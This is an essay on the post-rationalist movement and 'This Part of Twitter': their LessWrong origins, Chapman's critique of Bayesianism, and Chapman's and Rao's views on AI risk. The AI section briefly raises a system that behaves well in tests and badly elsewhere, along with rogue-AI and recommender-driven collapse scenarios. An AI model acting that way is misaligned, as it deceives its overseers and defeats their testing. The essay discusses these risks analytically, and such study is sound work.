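# Post-rationalism and TPOT ("This Part of Twitter"): the scene and its arguments about AI

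## How the scene formed: from LessWrong to "This Part of Twitter"

Post-rationalism is a loose movement of bloggers and Twitter users who came out of the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong, or who defined themselves against it. A post-rationalist, or "postrat", usually values the rationalists' tools for clear thinking but believes they leave out meaning, the body, intuition and context. Around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, postrats and their friends gathered in overlapping Twitter circles that took the name TPOT, short for "This Part of Twitter". The movement has no founding text or membership, and its best-known figures disagree sharply about artificial intelligence.

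The rationalist community began on blogs. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, launched the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, according to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and filled it with his own essays, which readers came to call the Sequences. They taught people to notice their biases and to hold beliefs as probabilities that shift with the evidence, an approach called Bayesianism, after Bayes' rule. AI risk was a concern from the beginning. Yudkowsky's chief interest, Tara Isabella Burton wrote in The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* (2023), was saving the world from a hostile AI that could wipe out humanity, and teaching better reasoning was partly a way to find people who would take the danger seriously. The anonymous critical essay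 *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) quotes a passage from the end of the Sequences in which Yudkowsky hoped that some readers would eventually give professional hours to the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 members of the community set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley, which taught the methods in workshops.

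### The writers scatter

LessWrong soon lost several of its leading writers. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, started the blog Slate Star Codex. Other leading contributors, including Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, also set up their own sites, as Sheon Han recounts in the Asterisk magazine essay *Rat Traps*. The Alignment Forum's *Rationalist Movement* entry dates the end of LessWrong's first era to 2014 and gives these departures as the main cause. They left a "diaspora" of blogs, Tumblr and Twitter accounts, and local meetups.

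Around the start of September 2014, Alexander published *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* on Slate Star Codex. It is a fantasy map with blogs as cities, separate continents for meetup groups and Tumblr, and a territory called "PostRationality". That territory baffled the blog's readers. One asked what the movement was, and another answered, "Insane?" Two commenters looked through the linked sites but learned little, and one of them found nothing outside ordinary LessWrong opinion. A commenter named Gabriel complained about another gap in the map and listed eighteen Twitter accounts, including his own, as a "ragtag band of misfits" who were not strictly rationalists, neoreactionaries or social justice activists. The list is not enough to prove any continuity with TPOT, but the same kind of crowd was evidently already on Twitter.

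### A reading circle in Berkeley

The most detailed first-hand account of the next step is *Postrationality: An Oral History*, a published talk by Gordon Seidoh Worley, a writer and Zen practitioner who belonged to the Berkeley rationalist scene. Worley dates the beginning to a house party in 2014 or 2015, in a conversation with Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii, who had been reading Robert Kegan, a psychologist who describes adult development as a series of stages. Worley and Ashkii kept talking until sunrise. The conversation led to a book club that met every two or three weeks. Mike Plotz took part, and Michael Valentine Smith, a CFAR instructor, joined later, after first trying to make the rationalist project work.

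The circle grew out of disappointment with CFAR's training. Many of its members' friends had taken the training and, in Worley's words, "still kind of sucked", meaning they were decent people who were not reaching their goals. This was awkward for a movement whose founder had described rationality as systematic winning. Worley thinks the rationalists had overgeneralised. Clever people can solve some problems by thinking hard about them, because nobody had bothered before, and the community assumed that problems in general were like this. The circle came to believe that the training lacked an "embodied" part, the work of turning a conclusion into a way of living.

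The group chose its reading accordingly. It read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that Worley considers a book about Zen in disguise. It also drew on the chapters about masks and trance in *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theatre, in which an actor puts on a mask and becomes the character. Rationalists read *Impro* too, but Han remembers them using it to cultivate a winning persona. Members of the group read two of Kegan's books, then the manual for his "subject-object interview", a method for assessing a person's stage of development, and practised the interview on each other. They also read David Chapman's online book *Meaningness*. Worley regards Chapman's "meta-rationality", the informal judgement of which formal method suits a situation, as post-rationality under another name.

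After the talk transcribed in *A Short History of Postrationality*, someone asked Worley whether postrationality had worked any better than the workshops. He had not measured anything, but he said that fifteen years earlier his average day had been a three or a four out of ten and that now every day was a nine. He gave Buddhist practice a good part of the credit. His recollection cannot separate the effect of the ideas from that of meditation or getting older. The complaint about CFAR is no better supported, since it rests on what a few people noticed about their friends, but it was sincere, came from insiders, and set the direction of the group.

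### Ribbonfarm, and who coined the word

The circle was also reading Ribbonfarm, the writer Venkatesh Rao's blog, which connected it to people who had never been rationalists. Ribbonfarm's *Full Archive* lists 1,117 posts from 2007 to 2024, so the blog began two years before LessWrong and cannot be its offshoot. Besides Rao, its authors included Sarah Perry, whose essays on ritual became classics in the scene, and Kevin Simler, who also had a following at his own blog, Melting Asphalt. Worley describes the readers as people with a modernist, rational outlook who were looking for what lay beyond it and had reached similar ideas by a different route. Han, who followed these blogs from outside, guessed that Ribbonfarm readers were very unlikely to watch the HBO series *Girls*. A commenter on Worley's talk thought Rao had been far more successful than Chapman at building scenes.

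Worley says he thinks he brought the word "postrationalist" into the Berkeley group, having thought a good deal about how postmodernism followed modernism. He later says he regrets "ever coining" it. He may well be right that he introduced the word to the group, but the dates contradict his claim to have coined it. Alexander's map used the term by early September 2014, and a reader of the map already associated it with Will Newsome, a LessWrong contributor. Later that year the blogger Darcey Riley began a series of posts to explain the term, because the map had prompted questions about it. A commenter on *Postrationality: An Oral History* quotes a passage in which Riley guessed that Newsome or Steve Rayhawk had invented the term and took the blame for redefining it to cover a cluster of blogs. Worley replied that he had forgotten about Riley's posts, and that readers should treat the talk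 as one data point for a complete history.

So the word was in public use before the reading circle existed, or at the latest while it was forming, and who coined it remains uncertain. The dates also qualify Worley's broader story, since the same commenter says the map already featured Chapman and the Ribbonfarm writers. The scene already existed in writing in 2014, and the Berkeley group is better understood as one of several places where people took up its ideas.

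### The move to Twitter

By 2016, people on Twitter were using "postrat" as a label for a group of posters, according to Know Your Meme, the encyclopedia of internet culture. Over the next few years the conversation moved there from the blogs. Burton partly credits Twitter's recommendation algorithms, which kept introducing postrats to older rationalists, and partly the pandemic, which moved lives online and isolated people, making them think harder about the company they were missing. In September 2020 Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced the "dawn of the metatribe" in a thread that several of Burton's interviewees knew. The metatribe was his name for a wider group of people who were spiritual without being religious or New Age, and political without being left, right or centre. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* estimated that postrat accounts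 had hundreds of thousands of followers between them by the end of 2021.

The circles first called themselves "ingroup", and then TPOT. The second name is a joke but also practical, since "this part" of Twitter is wherever the speaker happens to be. The scene had no central forum or membership list. People joined by following and replying to the regulars until the regulars followed them back, which made them "mutuals". They also talked in private group chats, Discord servers and Zoom rooms. TPOT was broader than post-rationalism, since some of its members had never been rationalists and some did not call themselves postrats.

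Postrats mixed sincerity with clowning, often within one post. A man who tweets as Prince Vogelfrei, and who once led a rationalist reading group, advised his followers to get over their fear of missing out by contemplating "the primordial love stories of rodent-like ancestors". eigenrobot, one of the most prominent pseudonymous accounts, had 43,000 followers when Burton wrote and kept a pinned tweet favouring gnosis over logic. eigenrobot's *a postrationalist syllabus* is the nearest thing the scene has to a canon. It opens by saying that post-rationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist", then ranks Perry as its most important writer and Chapman as second. Zero H. P. Lovecraft, with 98,000 followers, rejected the postrat label but had many postrat readers. Aella, whom Know Your Meme also counts as part of TPOT, is known for writing frankly about sex in the first person and is also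 partly a rationalist.

Outsiders found all this hard to argue with. Yudkowsky complained in December 2020 that postrats were "way too post to have a shared thesis". The anonymous critic thought they did have a thesis but blurred it on purpose, because they had concluded that stating their views plainly to a hostile public would make them easy targets. That may be true of some of them. A simpler explanation is that the circles grew out of friendships and shared jokes, and their members had never agreed on a thesis.

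### Vibecamp

In 2021 people in these circles began posting absurd pictures with captions like "this is how I imagine vibecamp", about a festival that did not exist. An attendee who blogs as mattiasinspace calls this a "hyperstition", something people make real by talking as if it already were, and adds that creating the actual festival took a lot of work. A core team formed a company, Vibecamp LLC, and rented Camp Champions, a summer camp two hours from Austin, Texas. A few hundred people came in 2022, most of whom had never met offline. The second camp, in June 2023, was at Camp Ramblewood in Maryland and drew more than 600 people over three days. A spin-off called Vibeclipse followed in Texas for the solar eclipse of April 2024, with relatively low ticket sales, and another camp was scheduled at Ramblewood that June.

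The organisers supplied a site and a loose timetable, which the campers filled with sessions. Jason Shen's *157: notes from vibecamp* lists sessions at the 2023 camp on grappling, improvisation and parenthood, and a self-help group for mid-level programmers after the arrival of human-level AI. About a hundred people did a loving-kindness meditation that gradually turned into a dance party. The organisers asked people not to take photographs, so that campers would feel free to express themselves. Campers at Vibeclipse discussed existential risk from AI, held vaguely neo-pagan rituals late at night, and ran a knockout tournament to find the best method of healing, which "lifestyle changes" won over MDMA therapy and other methods.

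Some of the first campers arrived alone, struggled to join the group and went home disappointed, according to mattiasinspace. The camp has excluded or removed people over their conduct. In 2023 it drew criticism for admitting the monarchist writer Curtis Yarvin, who left after one night. Lukas Rosenstock, who was in Germany and followed that year's camp through reports, read arguments about the gap between lurkers and micro-celebrities, and complaints from men about the shortage of women. His account is second-hand, but Shen, who attended, also says people discussed the ratio of men to women at the mess-hall tables.

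Rosenstock did attend a smaller gathering, Jesscamp, a few weeks later. About sixty people took over a hotel in a Black Forest village for a week of improvisation, clowning, hiking and the party game Werewolf. He found it egalitarian and kinder than Twitter. The campers were also mostly white and mostly male, and he estimated that about 80 per cent of them worked or had worked in technology. Rosenstock, Shen and mattiasinspace all say they were on the edge of the scene. At the camps, mattiasinspace noticed that nearly everyone he met said the same, including people who were plainly at the centre.

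### How it came apart

Worley's Berkeley circle had dissolved long before. He says people moved on with their lives, and the questions became less pressing because members felt they had answered them. The Twitter scene then became too big to hold together. Worley adds a harsher explanation, borrowed from Chapman's essay on "geeks, mops and sociopaths". In that model, a subculture begins with geeks, who create something new or devote themselves to it. It then attracts mops (members of the public), who come for a good time and contribute little. The crowd attracts sociopaths, who see a chance for status or money and reshape the subculture to suit the mops, until the geeks lose interest or control. Worley says that mops and sociopaths turned up and diluted the community.

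Chapman's essay is a staple of the scene and is on eigenrobot's syllabus. It flatters the people who cite it, since none of them cast themselves as mops, and Worley assured his listeners that they were all geeks. A LessWrong critique, *On "Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths"*, finds Chapman's definition of a subculture fuzzy and doubts that his social explanation is better than simpler ones, such as stagnation. Worley's own account includes two simpler explanations, that the founders had got what they came for and that the group outgrew any common purpose, and these explain most of what he describes.

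Worley's other worry, more specific to post-rationalism, is that outsiders cannot easily tell people who have mastered formal reasoning and seen its limits from people who never cared for it. Both recommend thinking less and paying more attention to the body. Worley came to regret the name because it let the second group pass for the first.

The names are still in use in 2026, but they no longer refer to a single conversation. Ribbonfarm's archive stops at 2024. Many people with prominent accounts also write on Substack, and TPOT had a visible cluster on the rival network Bluesky by 2023. Worley calls the community splintered and is not sure that post-rationalism is still a separate movement. He would like it to become more like a Zen lineage, with teachers who can guide people through a rationalist stage before they try to leave it.

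## The case against LessWrong-style rationality, and the replies

The most developed criticism of LessWrong-style rationality comes from David Chapman, who has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT. In his unfinished online book, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, he argues that formal methods fail by their own standards when people expect too much of them. Although the scene is interested in ritual and meditation, the book takes no side on what Chapman calls the Romantic critique, the complaint that rationalists neglect love, poetry or the spirit.

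### Four terms and a database

Chapman defines his main terms in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, on his site Meaningness. "Rationality" means systematic, formal methods of thinking and acting. It is a matter of degree, since mathematical logic is extremely formal, a company's personnel policy somewhat formal, and a to-do list hardly formal at all. "Reasonableness" is the ordinary good sense people use for everyday tasks such as making breakfast. "Rationalism" is any belief system that exaggerates what rationality can do, usually by promising that some method guarantees correct results. "Meta-rationality" is the informal judgement of how to use reasonable and rational methods in a particular situation, including choosing a method, adapting it, or noticing that it does not fit.

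He then ranks seven claims about rationality from weak to strong. He accepts the two weakest, that being rational is better than being irrational and that systematic methods often work. He rejects the four strongest, which run from "rationality is all anyone needs" to "a single master method guarantees the best result". His reason is what he calls nebulosity, meaning that everyday objects and categories are real but lack the sharp edges that formal reasoning needs. Where formal methods do work, Chapman thinks it is largely because people have engineered the world to suit them.

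A draft chapter, *Making meta-rationality available*, gives an invented example in which a newly hired programmer loses patience while the rest of the team argues about what a "product" really is. The newcomer thinks a product is an object in the database, which takes ten lines of code. The others are working out how that object will relate to an actual eggplant in a supermarket. They might have to decide how to record a bruised eggplant that the shop paid for but can't sell, or eggplants that are sold singly one week and by weight the next. The answers depend on whether the software is for reordering stock, charging customers or tracing a bad batch, rather than on any fact about eggplants. If the team decides badly, the code can run perfectly and still give the wrong stock figures.

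In another of Chapman's examples, a graduate student spends a week on a clever algorithm that avoids comparing every pair of species in a data set. The advisor asks for a rough estimate. A thousand species make about a million pairs, which a computer could probably compare in a minute. The algorithm may well have been sound, but the student needed to graduate and had no use for a method that scaled to a million species.

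Good engineers and supervisors already do this, and Chapman agrees. He thinks all technical work involves such judgements, that people mostly learn them by apprenticeship, and that naming the skill would help them use it deliberately. He also admits that very little is known about it. His closest thing to evidence is Ruthanne Huising's research on managers who studied how their whole company operated. They discovered that nobody was coordinating it, and about half of them gave up line management to work on reorganisation. This is good evidence that the wider view mattered to them, but Chapman does not report whether their companies did better.

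Chapman's book is still incomplete in 2026, with all of his criticism published but only some of his alternative. He expected to finish it in a few months, but nearly three years later he had completed two of its five Parts and wrote on Meaningness that he could not guess when, or whether, he would finish. In April 2024 *Part Three*, meant to explain how rationality works when it does, still carried an "unfinished" notice. By late 2024 he had drafted fifty thousand words of Part Four, on meta-rationality, which he estimated in *Turning meta-rationality inside-out* to be roughly a quarter of that Part. He published more pieces for *Software, meta-rationally* in February and May 2026.

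### The dispute over Bayes

Chapman's quarrel with the rationalists began with Bayesianism, which he thought they treated as an answer to everything. Scott Alexander defended it in 2013 in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. He compared Bayesians with people who think a belief is legitimate only when proved, and with people who notice that nothing is ever quite proved and conclude that it is best to believe nothing. Bayesians, he argued, avoid both mistakes by treating belief as a matter of degree.

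Chapman suspected that the first two were straw men, so Alexander described people he had met. During his medical training, a fellow student wanted to commit a psychiatric patient to hospital if there was any chance that the man would shoot himself. Alexander pointed out that there was "some chance" the student would do the same. He conceded that people manage daily life without probability theory, just as they speak without studying grammar, but argued that they need the theory in unfamiliar areas such as politics, religion or charity. Using numbers also lets people check whether the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

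Chapman replied in the comments that Bayesianism was "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking, though not wrong. If the word only meant weighing evidence and avoiding certainty, hardly anyone would disagree, and it would be nearly empty. He wanted something between "always apply Bayes' Rule" and "don't be an idiot". Alexander's practical argument is stronger, since asking "how likely?" would have corrected the student's mistake. But some Bayesians have claimed to have a complete theory of reasoning, which is much more than a useful habit.

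The boldest of them was the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose book manuscript had a cult following online before it came out in print, according to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference*. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) Jaynes argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to physical causes. In the book he called the rules of probability the "unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. His main support was a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946. Kevin Van Horn, a Bayesian statistician, summarises its assumptions in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, roughly as follows:

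- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
- Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A becomes more plausible.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is, and how plausible A is once B is granted. It rises smoothly with both.

With a further technical condition, any such system is probability theory on a different scale. One can relabel its plausibilities, without changing their order, so that P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

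Chapman's answer, in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, is that Cox's theorem concerns only the propositional calculus. That system joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and cannot look inside them. Take "everyone has a mother". In the propositional calculus this is a single unit, p, and "Edward has a mother" is another unit, q, with nothing to connect them. Logicians normally use the much stronger predicate calculus, which has symbols for "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). If x and y range over people, the sentence becomes:

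∀x ∃y Mother(y, x)

The formula ∀x ∃y Mother(y, x) means that everyone has a mother, so it follows that Edward has a mother. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x Mother(y, x), which means that one woman is the mother of everyone. Probability theory can assign a number to either sentence but cannot by itself represent the difference between them.

Chapman overstates the limits of probability theory in one of his examples. Suppose someone believes that no vertebrate has more than one father. Then DNA tests give a 99 per cent probability that Arthur is Edward's father, 99 per cent that Harold is, and 1 per cent that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. The belief should weaken, and Chapman says that working out how is outside the scope of probability theory, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. The belief can be true only if Arthur is not the father, Harold is not, or they are the same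 animal. Each of these has a probability of 1 per cent, so the belief can now have a probability of at most 3 per cent. This calculation still requires predicate logic to show that two different fathers would contradict the belief.

Other Bayesians disagreed about how much the criticism mattered. *Probability Does Extend Logic* (2016) dismisses it as mostly a complaint about notation and ambiguous English. Van Horn's reply, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (July 2017), was more generous. He agreed that probability does not extend the predicate calculus, and had thought this too obvious to mention. He said Jaynes did not know mathematical logic well and so failed to identify which logic he had extended. Van Horn's defence was that people use predicate calculus to build a model of some part of the world, and then use probability to reason about what is uncertain within it.

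Van Horn had also just proved a stronger version of Cox's result. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from four requirements, each preserving some feature of ordinary propositional logic, and derives both the rules of probability and specific probabilities. For example, if all anyone knows is that exactly one of six outcomes will happen, each has a probability of one sixth. The theorem strengthens Jaynes's position on propositional logic, but it does not cover logic that uses "all" and "some".

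There are ways to give probabilities to such sentences. In the discussion of Van Horn's post, a commenter imagined ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white, which makes 2²⁰ (about a million) possible worlds. If each world has a probability, the probability of "all ravens are black" is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. Someone else objected that nobody can write out such a list for the real world, and that making a new list for every small problem is not a universal method.

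Another commenter recalled a further difficulty from the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which is that general laws can end up with a probability of zero in an infinite world. If each raven independently has a 99 per cent chance of being black, the chance that all of them are black is about 37 per cent for a hundred ravens, about 0.004 per cent for a thousand, and zero for infinitely many. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, however many black ravens are observed. One solution is to give the law itself a probability above zero at the start, but Cox's theorem does not determine what that probability should be.

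So Chapman wins the narrow point that Cox's theorem does not make probability the whole of logic, and his best-informed opponent agrees. Chapman concedes that he knows of no rival to probability that is more useful for handling uncertainty. Van Horn's division of labour does not answer the question the software team faced, which is where a good model comes from.

Yudkowsky later answered Chapman with a different argument, which *Why I'm Not A Postrat* quotes. He wrote that thermodynamics still holds during a game of tennis, even though that is a bad time to think about it. In the same way, Bayes' rule could be the standard that all good reasoning approximates without being a method for people to follow. Chapman denies that any such fixed standard exists, and no theorem about propositions can settle whether he is right.

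### What argument is thought to leave out

The post-rationalist case for meditation comes from people who found that careful thinking had not helped them to live, rather than from the arguments above. Tyler Alterman told Burton, in The New Atlantis, that his time in effective altruism was like a "vitamin deficiency". He had screened possible friends for their value as allies and put his creative interests aside as useless. After depression and a disabling stomach illness, he came to think of intuition as a powerful way to find out what is true.

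Sarah Perry used a similar comparison for ritual. She doubted that any single ritual order would last forever, but thought there might be ritual "micronutrients or vitamins" that people could identify and supply in new ways as technology changed. On this view, people have to perform a ritual to benefit from it, and being persuaded by an essay that ritual is good for them isn't enough, just as reading about vitamin C doesn't supply the vitamin.

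The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke offers a historical explanation for the deficiency. In a recorded conversation with Chapman, Andrew Conner, who has written about both men's work, summarised Vervaeke's fifty-hour lecture series on the "meaning crisis". According to this account, people in the Bronze Age found meaning all around them without looking for it. Later they learned to reflect on their own thinking and began to picture a perfect divine realm apart from the world. They developed prayer, meditation and philosophical dialogue to connect the two. Medieval Christianity provided an ordered cosmos, a ranking of values and a story that led to redemption. The Reformation, science and modern philosophy then dismantled all three.

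Vervaeke thinks argument cannot repair the damage because knowing that something is true is only one kind of knowledge. People also know how to do things, know what a situation is like from the inside, and know things by taking part in them. A sense of meaning depends heavily on these other kinds, which statements cannot supply. He therefore recommends dialogue, imaginative "serious play", meditation, and physical disciplines such as tai chi.

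Chapman disagrees with the diagnosis. He thinks people have lost nothing and now understand meaning better than they ever did. They are unhappy, he argues, because they expect meanings to be perfectly definite, and when they find that meanings are nebulous, they conclude that there are none. He also asked why these practices should work now when they failed to close the gap in the period when people invented them. Conner could only guess at an answer. The question is a good one, although Chapman had watched only about two of the lectures. Conner pointed out that Chapman's own book on meaning contains few worked-out practices, and Chapman agreed.

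Worley turned to the body and to Zen for a more personal reason. In *A Short History of Postrationality* he recalls that he was anxious and depressed, with low self-esteem, and that thinking about his problems arguably made them worse. He needed experiences that showed him another way to live. Meditation also helped him notice how much he was interpreting everything through a story about the world, which he had been unable to see. It would have been hard for an argument to do this, because he would have fitted it into the story.

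### Objections and replies

Rationalists commonly reply that Yudkowsky defined rationality as winning, so if meditation helps people win, it is rational and post-rationality has nothing to add. Worley accepts that one can define the word that way, but he objects to how rationalists behave. He thinks the typical rationalist is secretly a logical positivist, hoping to build a complete account of the world from first principles, and that many who disown the idea still act on it. He admits that he has to psychologise to make this claim, since it is about what other people privately assume. The rationalists are right about the definition, but that does not show that their training works.

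Some post-rationalists argue that true beliefs are not always the most useful ones. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who argues that true beliefs help people only when they act on those beliefs and would suffer for being wrong. On other matters, she says, people do better to believe whatever benefits them. The anonymous critic who wrote the piece agrees that honesty can have disadvantages, but remembers adults in the 2008 housing crash who refused to acknowledge problems that were already hurting them. Mann's advice also requires people to know in advance which beliefs they will have to act on.

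The same critic accuses postrats of using vagueness to avoid criticism. They defend a modest claim, such as that Bayesian methods are not a complete guide to thinking, and then argue as if they had shown that all knowledge is local and universal laws do not exist. The critic's counterexample is data compression. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are more files of any given length than there are shorter files to represent them, and this must be true in any universe. This is a fair objection to the looser talk on Twitter, but a much weaker one to Chapman, who accepts that elementary mathematics may be perfectly objective and who numbered the claims he rejects. He insists in *Meta-rational practices* (2024) that there can be no technical manual for meta-rationality, and elsewhere he compares learning it to learning medicine. But doctors can check whether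 their patients recover, and Chapman has not yet proposed a comparable test.

Worley largely concedes another objection, that the post-rationalist label gives cover to astrology and other beliefs that never passed through any rational stage. He thinks people who had never understood modernism used postmodernism in the same way. Some rationalists explored such ideas too. Burton attended a large rationalist meetup in 2018 that included a talk on Tarot, and Leverage Research, an institute that hired many rationalists, looked into energy healing and mesmerism. Worley hopes for a Zen-style lineage in which teachers certify their successors. But he also says that most Buddhists have not fully engaged with rationalist thought, so a Buddhist certificate is not evidence that its holder has.

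Burton and Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, object from the religious side. Sargeant thinks postrats notice that believers are more satisfied with life and then try religion "like it's recreational drugs". Burton adds that they care about what spirituality does for them and treat its claims to truth as irrelevant or obsolete. Chapman could reply that meaning is neither an objective fact nor a private invention, so whether a ritual is true is the wrong question. That reply works for lighting candles at the solstice but not for the resurrection of Christ, which either happened or did not. And if churchgoers are more satisfied partly because they believe, people who borrow the practice without the belief may not get the benefit. Vervaeke himself told Burton that growing wise takes a lasting community, ideally one with a tradition behind it, and few people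 who are only sampling religions will find one.

People who defend a practice by its effects also need evidence of those effects, and the scene has little. Worley measured nothing and offered only his own recollections and the fact that about five to seven people had told him his writing was important to them.

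## Three views of AI: David Chapman, Venkatesh Rao and janus

David Chapman and Venkatesh Rao both think LessWrong has the wrong picture of how minds work, but they reached opposite conclusions about AI. Rao wrote in 2022 that special fears of AI made no more sense than a fear of ghosts. Chapman argued in his 2023 book *Better without AI* that people should shut down the AI systems they already have. The pseudonymous writer janus started instead from what language models do when they produce text.

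### Chapman: danger without a superhuman mind

When Chapman wrote, AI ethics researchers were already worried about unfair treatment by companies and states, such as software that repeats old patterns of discrimination, while AI safety researchers studied how a future system might kill everyone. Chapman takes both concerns seriously but thinks they leave out a wide range of disasters in between, up to the scale of the twentieth century's wars and dictatorships. Chapman (2023) argues that current systems could cause an apocalypse without further technical progress.

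Chapman thinks people should worry about what an AI has the power to do rather than how intelligent it is. As in his meta-rationality, he begins by questioning how other people have framed the problem. Writers on AI risk often argue that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so a cleverer machine would dominate humans. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Their power grew as cultures accumulated technology, and it rose sharply in the industrial revolution, almost certainly without a matching rise in inborn intelligence. He would therefore ask which particular powers an AI might gain, such as the ability to break into computers, and guard against those.

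The history is a good reason to doubt that intelligence automatically turns into power. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI trained on humanity's written record starts with much of the knowledge humans took so long to accumulate. In a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) also says the danger comes from raw power. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole risk, forgetting that the same power would make it easier for anyone to create dangerous technologies.

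In the chapter summaries from Fluidity (2024), the authorised audiobook edition, Chapman answers the common objection that machines cannot have real goals. He argues that agency has no sharp boundary and that the danger does not seem to depend on "real" agency. Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023) adds that people who look only for human-like agency may overlook systems that do similar harm in inhuman ways.

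His main example is the recommender system, the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies train recommenders to hold attention, because attention sells advertising. If anger at political opponents holds attention best, the system shows people more posts that make them angry. Writers, activists and politicians notice what spreads and produce more of it, which gives the system new material to learn from. Over time, this loop could produce ideologies that nobody designed. Governments and universities would lose their ability to make sense of events, and the hostility might end in social collapse or a world war. This could happen even if the software didn't understand politics and nobody wanted a war. One audiobook episode on these scenarios mentions Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial", in which a start-up builds a program that writes perfectly divisive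 statements, then collapses because its staff fight over one of them.

Chapman proposes seven kinds of action. He wants to end digital surveillance, which would deprive recommender systems of personal data, and to make computer security mandatory, which would prevent the break-ins that many doom stories rely on. He wants people to mistrust machine learning, which he considers unfixably unreliable, and researchers to find out how current systems work and develop safer replacements. He also proposes that individuals resist the ideologies that recommender systems spread, that people recognise that AI is probably doing more harm than good, and that AI be given a bad public image. He thinks a bad image would hurt AI research because most of its money comes from the advertising industry, which may be funding it largely to improve its own reputation.

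Some rationalist readers liked these practical steps but thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment theory as abstract work on far-fetched scenarios. They have a point, since better security and less surveillance would do little about a system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Someone has to study how training produces such behaviour. His low opinion of machine learning has also held up poorly. The models still make mistakes, but they have become far more capable than the ones he was describing.

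*Moderate apocalypses* (chavenet, 2025) introduced the book to the discussion site MetaFilter, where one reader raised a different objection to the recommender scenario. The reader complained that it relied on an "overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimated how well people adapt.

Some large experiments support that reader. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what consenting users saw for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms in an election campaign affect attitudes and behavior?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, some of whom got a chronological feed instead of the algorithm's ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. *Like-minded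 sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The results ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, already a small effect, on each of eight measures of attitudes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the 2020 results. Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" feed in the comparison had less misinformation than usual. Later experiments on X did find effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign and used a browser extension to move hostile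 and antidemocratic political posts up or down their feeds for ten days. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party, and those who saw fewer felt warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in the United States.

Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranking on made some opinions more conservative, but turning it off did not reverse the shift, apparently because people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Neither change affected hostility between the parties.

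These experiments show that feeds can change political feelings and opinions, though the changes fell far short of social collapse. They could not test Chapman's whole loop, because they altered the feeds of a few thousand people while journalists and politicians went on writing for everyone else. His scenario remains possible, but he also says that the decay of critical institutions is "well under way" because of AI. Evidence for that would have to come from the institutions themselves.

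### Rao: no mind, no special danger

Chapman considers whether a machine has a mind mostly irrelevant to the danger, but for Rao the question is central to his argument. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao accepts that AI carries the same sorts of risk as other technologies. Drones can kill efficiently, software can misread X-rays, and trading algorithms can lose billions. He thinks engineers can manage these risks as they manage the risk of a bridge collapsing. He argues against the additional fear that a superintelligent system would form its own intentions and turn on people.

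Rao argues that words such as "intelligence", "intention" and "sentience" mean something only when they describe a being that has experiences. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he says there is something it is like to be a bat, and he assumes the same of a salamander. He thinks a special fear of AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, and if its experience connects it to reality more fully than ours does in at least one respect.

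In Rao's view, people who fear AI skip the first condition. They measure something, such as how many moves ahead a program can look in the board game Go. When the number rises, they conclude that intelligence is rising, and assume that sentience and intention are rising with it. Then they imagine a single being with all these traits enlarged, call it "superintelligence", and predict how it will behave.

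Rao's counterexample is a printed bus schedule, which arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead before it starts to repeat. By that measure it is "smarter" than anyone who cannot memorise it, but it plainly has no mind. A high score on one scale therefore does not show that something has a mind.

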